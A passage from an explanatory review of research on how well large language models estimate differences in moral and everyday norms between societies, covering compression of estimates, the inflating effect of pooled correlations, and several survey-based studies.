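Compression looks like a fault that a researcher could correct by stretching the estimates. With correlations this weak, stretching would make them worse. Suppose a forecaster gets the average over all societies right, so that only the differences between them matter. If c is compression and r is the correlation, the squared error for one scenario, relative to a forecast of no differences at all, is:

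relative error = 1 + c² − 2rc

GPT-5's average figures give a result of 0.98, so its estimates would be only 2% better than giving every society the same number. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be 9% better, and Claude Opus 4.6 no better. If GPT-5's estimates had the full measured spread (c = 1) and the same correlation, the error would rise to 1.46. The error is lowest when c equals r, so a forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should predict small differences. The weak correlation is therefore a more serious problem than the small spread of the estimates.

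These figures are for an average scenario, and the models did better where societies differ more. They also did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The behaviours that were easy to predict were largely the same for all four models.

Eriksson and colleagues found that the correlations were higher for behaviours that respondents said would be wrong mainly because they were vulgar. They preregistered this prediction for the three newer models, and it held for all three. One explanation they offer is that people write more about cultural differences over kissing than over newspapers. If that is right, models might also do better on sex before marriage or homosexuality than on the average everyday scenario. The explanation is still tentative because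 it rests on only 15 behaviours.

### How much of the weakness is noise?

Eriksson and colleagues measured the noise in the survey averages by calculating split-half reliability across societies for each scenario. The resulting noise ceiling averages 0.90.

The models' answers also varied from one call to the next. To estimate the reliability of the five-call average, Eriksson and colleagues compared the average of the first two calls with that of the third and fourth. The estimated reliability ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5.4 to 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.6. They used both reliabilities in the attenuation formula to correct each scenario's correlation.

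Compression needs a different correction, because sampling noise adds to the spread of the survey averages. Noise in one half of the respondents is unrelated to noise in the other, so the covariance between the two halves' averages reflects only real differences. The square root of that covariance gives the spread without noise.

| Model | Correlation across societies | After correction | Compression | After correction |
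|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The corrections are small because the survey averages are reliable enough, at roughly 0.8, for a perfect forecaster to score high. Its score would fall to 0.33 only if the reliability were about 0.11, which is what one or two respondents per society would give. Dropping every average based on fewer than 20 ratings raised the correlations by 0.02 at most.

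The corrected compression is, if anything, too favourable to the models, because their random variation still counts as spread. Removing it would lower the ratio from 0.47 to about 0.36 for GPT-5.4, whose answers are the least repeatable of the four.

### Other prompts, languages and respondents

The weak result might be due to the language of the prompts. The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in local languages, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression also moved closer to one, but more spread did not always mean much more accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's compression doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

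The researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using all four countries' languages for each country. Using each society's own language brought the estimated differences between societies closer to the surveyed ones for two models but not for the other two, and all the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, so any difference between a model's estimates for the two had to come from the country's name. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between these two countries, in English or in Arabic.

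Changing the response scale made little difference. With a scale from 0 to 100, or with a direct question about how appropriate the behaviour is, compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 and the correlations between 0.22 and 0.33. The main prompt lacked a space before the name of the scenario. Adding the space for a subset of 26 societies barely changed the correlations.

#### Convenience samples

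The study's main limitation is its human data. Local teams recruited whoever they could reach by email, social media and similar routes, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. A model might represent a country's norms accurately and still fail to match its students' answers.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 in 54 societies that had enough student respondents. The students' averages had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the full samples. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' averages when the prompt asked about university students, and 0.28 when it asked about people in general. A simple mismatch between students and other people is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the full samples were mostly students too, so the test can't show how students at these universities differ from the rest of the country.

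Their other reply is that the same respondents' values resemble those in nationally representative surveys. Across 70 to 74 societies, the correlation was 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. If the everyday ratings had a correlation of only 0.73 with national norms, a perfect forecaster of those norms would still score about 0.73, more than twice the best model's 0.33. The samples may represent everyday norms less well than belief in God, which varies enormously between societies. But they would have to be very unrepresentative to explain the whole result. A probability sample would settle the question.

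### Do models know rich societies better?

Earlier research found that models match Western and English-speaking populations best. The everyday norms seem at first to show the same pattern. After removing each model's general tendency to rate a society too high or too low, Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors in societies with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and health. Correlations between the index and the size of the errors ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across 85 societies.

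Much of this difference in accuracy may come from the ratings themselves. In more developed societies, the average ratings covered a wider range, from clearly inappropriate to clearly appropriate. The models' estimates covered an even wider range everywhere, so their errors were bound to be larger where the survey averages were close together. More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms, which a model can predict without knowing anything specific about the society.

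When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, most of the link between development and error disappeared. A difference of one standard deviation in development went with a change in error of −0.17 to +0.15 standard deviations, depending on the model. However, development and the range of ratings correlate at 0.71, so the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects. A further comparison also suggests that the link is weak. The models reproduced how a society departs from the world average no better in the West than elsewhere, and slightly better in Asia.

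A Western default did appear when the prompt named no society. The models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. However, the survey averages of between 3 and 23 other societies matched these answers better than the actual American average did.

#### Predicting change

The same problem arises when models estimate a society's past ratings. Eriksson and colleagues had comparable earlier ratings, from 2000 to 2003, for 26 societies and 120 scenarios, and they asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Averaged over societies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated changes correlated at 0.46 with the measured ones. The correlations for the other three models were between 0.00 and 0.24.

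Even these figures depend heavily on headphones, which became much more acceptable as people began carrying music players and phones. Without the ten headphones scenarios, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.35 and the others' to about zero or slightly below. The two surveys had different participants and somewhat different questionnaires, so some of the measured change may not be real.

### How pooling produces a high correlation

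Other studies report correlations of up to 0.90 between models' scores and national averages from the World Values Survey. The difference comes partly from pooling every combination of country and question into one calculation. A model can do well on this pooled measure mostly by knowing how acceptable people generally find each act.

Here are invented approval rates for four acts in three countries, with two forecasts. Forecast 1 gives all countries the same figure. Forecast 2 gives each country its own:

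| | Survey: A | Survey: B | Survey: C | Forecast 1: all countries | Forecast 2: A | Forecast 2: B | Forecast 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Abortion | 20% | 35% | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Divorce | 45% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Contraception | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Forecast 1 contains no information about how the countries differ, yet its pooled correlation over the 12 pairs is 0.95. Forecast 2 ranks the countries in exactly the wrong order on every act, so its correlation across countries is −1 each time, but its pooled correlation is still 0.79.

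A researcher can avoid this by calculating the correlation across countries for each question and then averaging the correlations, as Eriksson and colleagues did, or by subtracting each question's average over all countries before pooling. A researcher who keeps the pooled correlation can at least compare it with the one for a forecast that ignores the country, such as forecast 1.

### Correlations with the World Values Survey and Pew

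In an early study of this kind, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) used the 19 acts from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and eight moral questions that Pew Research Center had asked in 40 countries in 2013. For GPT-3, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" with those of the same sentences with "never" in place of "always". They repeated this with four other pairs of words and averaged the results. In a second version, GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions.

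GPT-3's correlations with the national averages were 0.41 and 0.35 on the World Values Survey, and 0.50 and 0.66 on the Pew questions. GPT-2's correlation on the World Values Survey was only 0.21. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a test of variation between cultures, but each data point is a country paired with a topic, so the correlations mix differences between countries with differences between topics. Ramezani and Xu also ran the models without naming a country, which gives a baseline for judging how much the name adds.

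Some of their other results do compare countries on one topic at a time. GPT-3 underestimated how acceptable homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage are in rich Western countries, and it overestimated how acceptable abortion is in the other countries. Both errors would shrink the gap between the two groups on these topics, which is consistent with compression.

Newer models have much higher pooled correlations, but the method matters as much as the model. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew's questions, while several older models had negative correlations. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) used nearly the same data but asked each model to recall a country's norms and reason step by step before giving a score.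 With this method, GPT-4o reached 0.89 on the World Values Survey and 0.88 on Pew's questions. The best of the 20 models, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.90 and 0.89.

Both studies pool countries and topics. *EvalMORAAL* uses 1,045 country-topic combinations from the World Values Survey and 312 from Pew, and presents this as a strength because it keeps topics separate instead of giving each country one overall moral score. This is an improvement, but the high correlation could still come mostly from predicting that people everywhere accept divorce more than terrorism.

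The models also look less accurate when judged by the size of their errors than by the correlation. On abortion and homosexuality, the three best models were off by about 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1.4 points on the survey's ten-point scale. That is larger than the one-point gap between Greece and Argentina on abortion in 2017.

*EvalMORAAL* reports an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, and attributes the gap to possible shortcomings in the models' training data. That may be right, but a correlation across topics also depends on how much the average verdicts vary. If people in a country condemn nearly every act on the list, those averages are close together, and errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The everyday-norms study found a similar problem with comparisons between rich and poor societies.

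Missing answers can also create differences between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations* counts "don't know" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes it stricter than "never justifiable". *EvalMORAAL* counts it as neutral. Suppose a tenth of a country's respondents answer "don't know" and the rest answer 1. The average should be 1, but it would be 0.9 by the first method and 1.45 by the second. Leaving these respondents out would avoid both errors.

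### Studies that compare countries question by question

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) shows how much pooling matters in real data. Wang used two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate 685 respondents in each of 30 countries answering 42 questions from the European Social Survey. For Qwen, the pooled correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.82, but the median correlation across countries on a single question was 0.44. Pooling was especially misleading here because the questions had scales of different lengths, so questions answered from 0 to 10 tended to have higher averages than those answered from 1 to 5. Wang reports the pooled figure only as a counterexample.

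The European Social Survey draws probability samples, and random halves of Wang's human data gave country averages that correlated at 0.98, so neither convenience sampling nor noise can explain the modest result. The study's weakness is that its models are far less capable than those in the everyday-norms study. In Wang's main test of the country's name, the simulated averages were compressed to 0.22 to 0.28 times the real spread between countries. The everyday-norms study also found compression, which makes it less likely that the samples alone or the models alone caused it.

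On 11 of the 42 questions, the simulation tended to rank countries backwards. The worst correlation, −0.82, was for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11 questions, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, such as less agreement. Survey respondents saw what the numbers meant, but Qwen's prompt gave only the range. Qwen may therefore have misread the scale rather than held false beliefs about which Europeans accept homosexuality.

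Wang tested this explanation by labelling both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name to the prompt had previously made the rankings worse on questions with reversed scales, but with the labels it improved them on eight out of ten. A correlation of −0.82 can therefore result from an unlabelled scale rather than a lack of knowledge, so researchers should check the scale's direction before interpreting a negative correlation.

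The average of the other countries in the same region was also a better predictor than the simulation. Its median correlation was 0.55, and its error in predicting levels was less than a third of the simulation's. This baseline requires survey results from those other countries, which the model didn't receive, but it is the obvious alternative for a researcher whose survey is missing one country.

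#### Distances between countries

Some studies test whether models capture which countries are alike, rather than which approve more. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the similarities between 43 countries in models' internal representations with the similarities in those countries' World Values Survey answers. It puts 35 measures of values on the same scale across countries, then combines them into a profile for each country. The scaling removes the differences between questions that inflate a pooled correlation.

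Over the 903 pairs of countries, the models' correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone and 0.28 for membership of different world regions. The models therefore reflected values at least as well as geography did, and in some cases clearly better. But distance has no direction, so a model could correctly place Egypt far from Sweden without indicating which is more permissive.

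Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini the survey's questions in each country's languages, without naming the country, to test whether language alone brings out local values. They calculated correlations across questions within each country, which give little evidence of how well the model captures differences between countries. They also compared the distances between countries, which is more relevant here. Western countries were closer to the rest of the world in GPT-4o-mini's answers than in the survey responses.

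The effect varied by subject. The model's answers on tax evasion, bribery and similar acts were close to "never" in every language and hardly differed between countries. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's did. The method also gives the same estimate to any two countries whose respondents all answered in the same language, so it can't predict differences between them.

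*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) avoids pooling by comparing whole distributions of opinion, one question at a time, in 12 Asian countries and territories. It found that models matched opinion on broad social issues better than opinion on religion, and that prompting in local languages only partly helped. Its distances measure how well the models fit each country separately, so they do not show whether the models rank the countries correctly.

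| Study | Does the main correlation pool questions and countries? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and Xu, World Values Survey | Yes | 0.35 to 0.41 (GPT-3) |
| *Exploring Cultural Variations*, World Values Survey | Yes | 0.50 (GPT-4o) |
| *EvalMORAAL*, World Values Survey | Yes | 0.89 (GPT-4o), 0.90 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Wang, European Social Survey | Both versions reported | 0.82 pooled, 0.44 by question (Qwen 2.5-7B) |
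| *The Culture Within*, World Values Survey | No, it compares distances between profiles | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, everyday norms | No | 0.23 to 0.33 (four models) |

The unpooled results are all well below 0.90, but they can't be used to rank the models because the surveys cover different subjects. None of these studies tested one of the strongest current models on abortion or divorce and reported a separate cross-country correlation for each act. The *EvalMORAAL* data would allow that calculation for 20 older models without new prompts.

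#### Amount of disagreement between countries

A model might fail to rank countries but still predict which topics divide them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the models' variance across countries with the real variance, topic by topic. For the 19 acts in the World Values Survey, the correlation was slightly negative for all five models and never statistically significant.

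The reported variances are 0.004 to 0.021 for the models' scores and 0.075 for the survey's. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the models greatly understate the variation in moral verdicts, because their scores are differences in log probability, which are not in the same units as the survey's. The models were also small and old, such as GPT-2 and a small version of BLOOM.

Models may make errors about other cultures because their internal representations of right and wrong affect their estimates. *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025) studied 12 models using norms from 75 countries. Errors on culturally distinctive scenarios were related to how the models internally represented those norms in terms of right and wrong. The conflict between these representations and the models' cultural estimates tended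 to be greater in instruction-tuned models. This could help explain why estimates for different societies are too alike, although the study did not measure this compression directly.

### How answers hang together

All the scores so far treat each question separately. They miss whether the people who accept one act also accept another. Suppose half of 100 people accept abortion and half accept euthanasia. The same two percentages fit very different populations:

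| | Accept both | Accept only abortion | Accept only euthanasia | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Population 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Population 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A forecast of 50/50 on each question would be perfect for all three populations under any distance measure or proper scoring rule. But it would not show whether the country has two opposed camps, as in population 1, or whether opinion on one act is unrelated to opinion on the other, as in population 2. Predicting how many people would accept a law permitting both acts requires knowing which is true.

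Williams and colleagues tested this kind of structure with the World Values Survey. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One used persona prompts, and the other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 already trained on Reddit posts from each group.

For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the groups' average answers. If groups that are stricter on abortion are also stricter on divorce, for example, that correlation is positive. After leaving out 18 questions without ordered answers, they had 175 questions and therefore 15,225 pairs. They then checked how well the pattern of correlations in the simulated answers matched the pattern in the human answers:

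| | Match between questions | Typical error in the correlations | Match between 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 |

Both methods came much closer to the shuffled data than to the human ceiling. Sampling noise in the survey can't explain this, because two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly.

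OpinionGPT did better than persona prompts on single questions, where its answer distributions were closer to people's for eight of the ten groups, but worse at reproducing which questions go together. Williams and colleagues conclude that a good score on separate questions can hide a failure to reproduce the relationships between them. The evidence for this general failure is stronger than the evidence that persona prompts reproduce those relationships better than OpinionGPT. Persona prompts did better on both measures only at the level of topics, and OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error at the level of questions.

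The study uses one small model, and every correlation uses just ten groups. These groups overlap, since a German woman can also be a conservative. The confidence intervals around the match account for random variation in the model's answers but not for the choice of groups, so another ten might give different results.

The correlations also concern groups rather than individuals. Answers to two questions can be correlated across groups even if they are unrelated among the people within each group. Williams and colleagues could not examine individuals because they sampled 500 separate answers to each question, with each simulated person answering only one. They suggest having each simulated respondent answer the questions in sequence, with the earlier answers in the prompt. Researchers could then count how many simulated people accept both abortion and euthanasia and compare that number with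 the survey. They would also have to check whether the answers fit together too neatly, as they did for the simulated Americans and Lithuanians described earlier.
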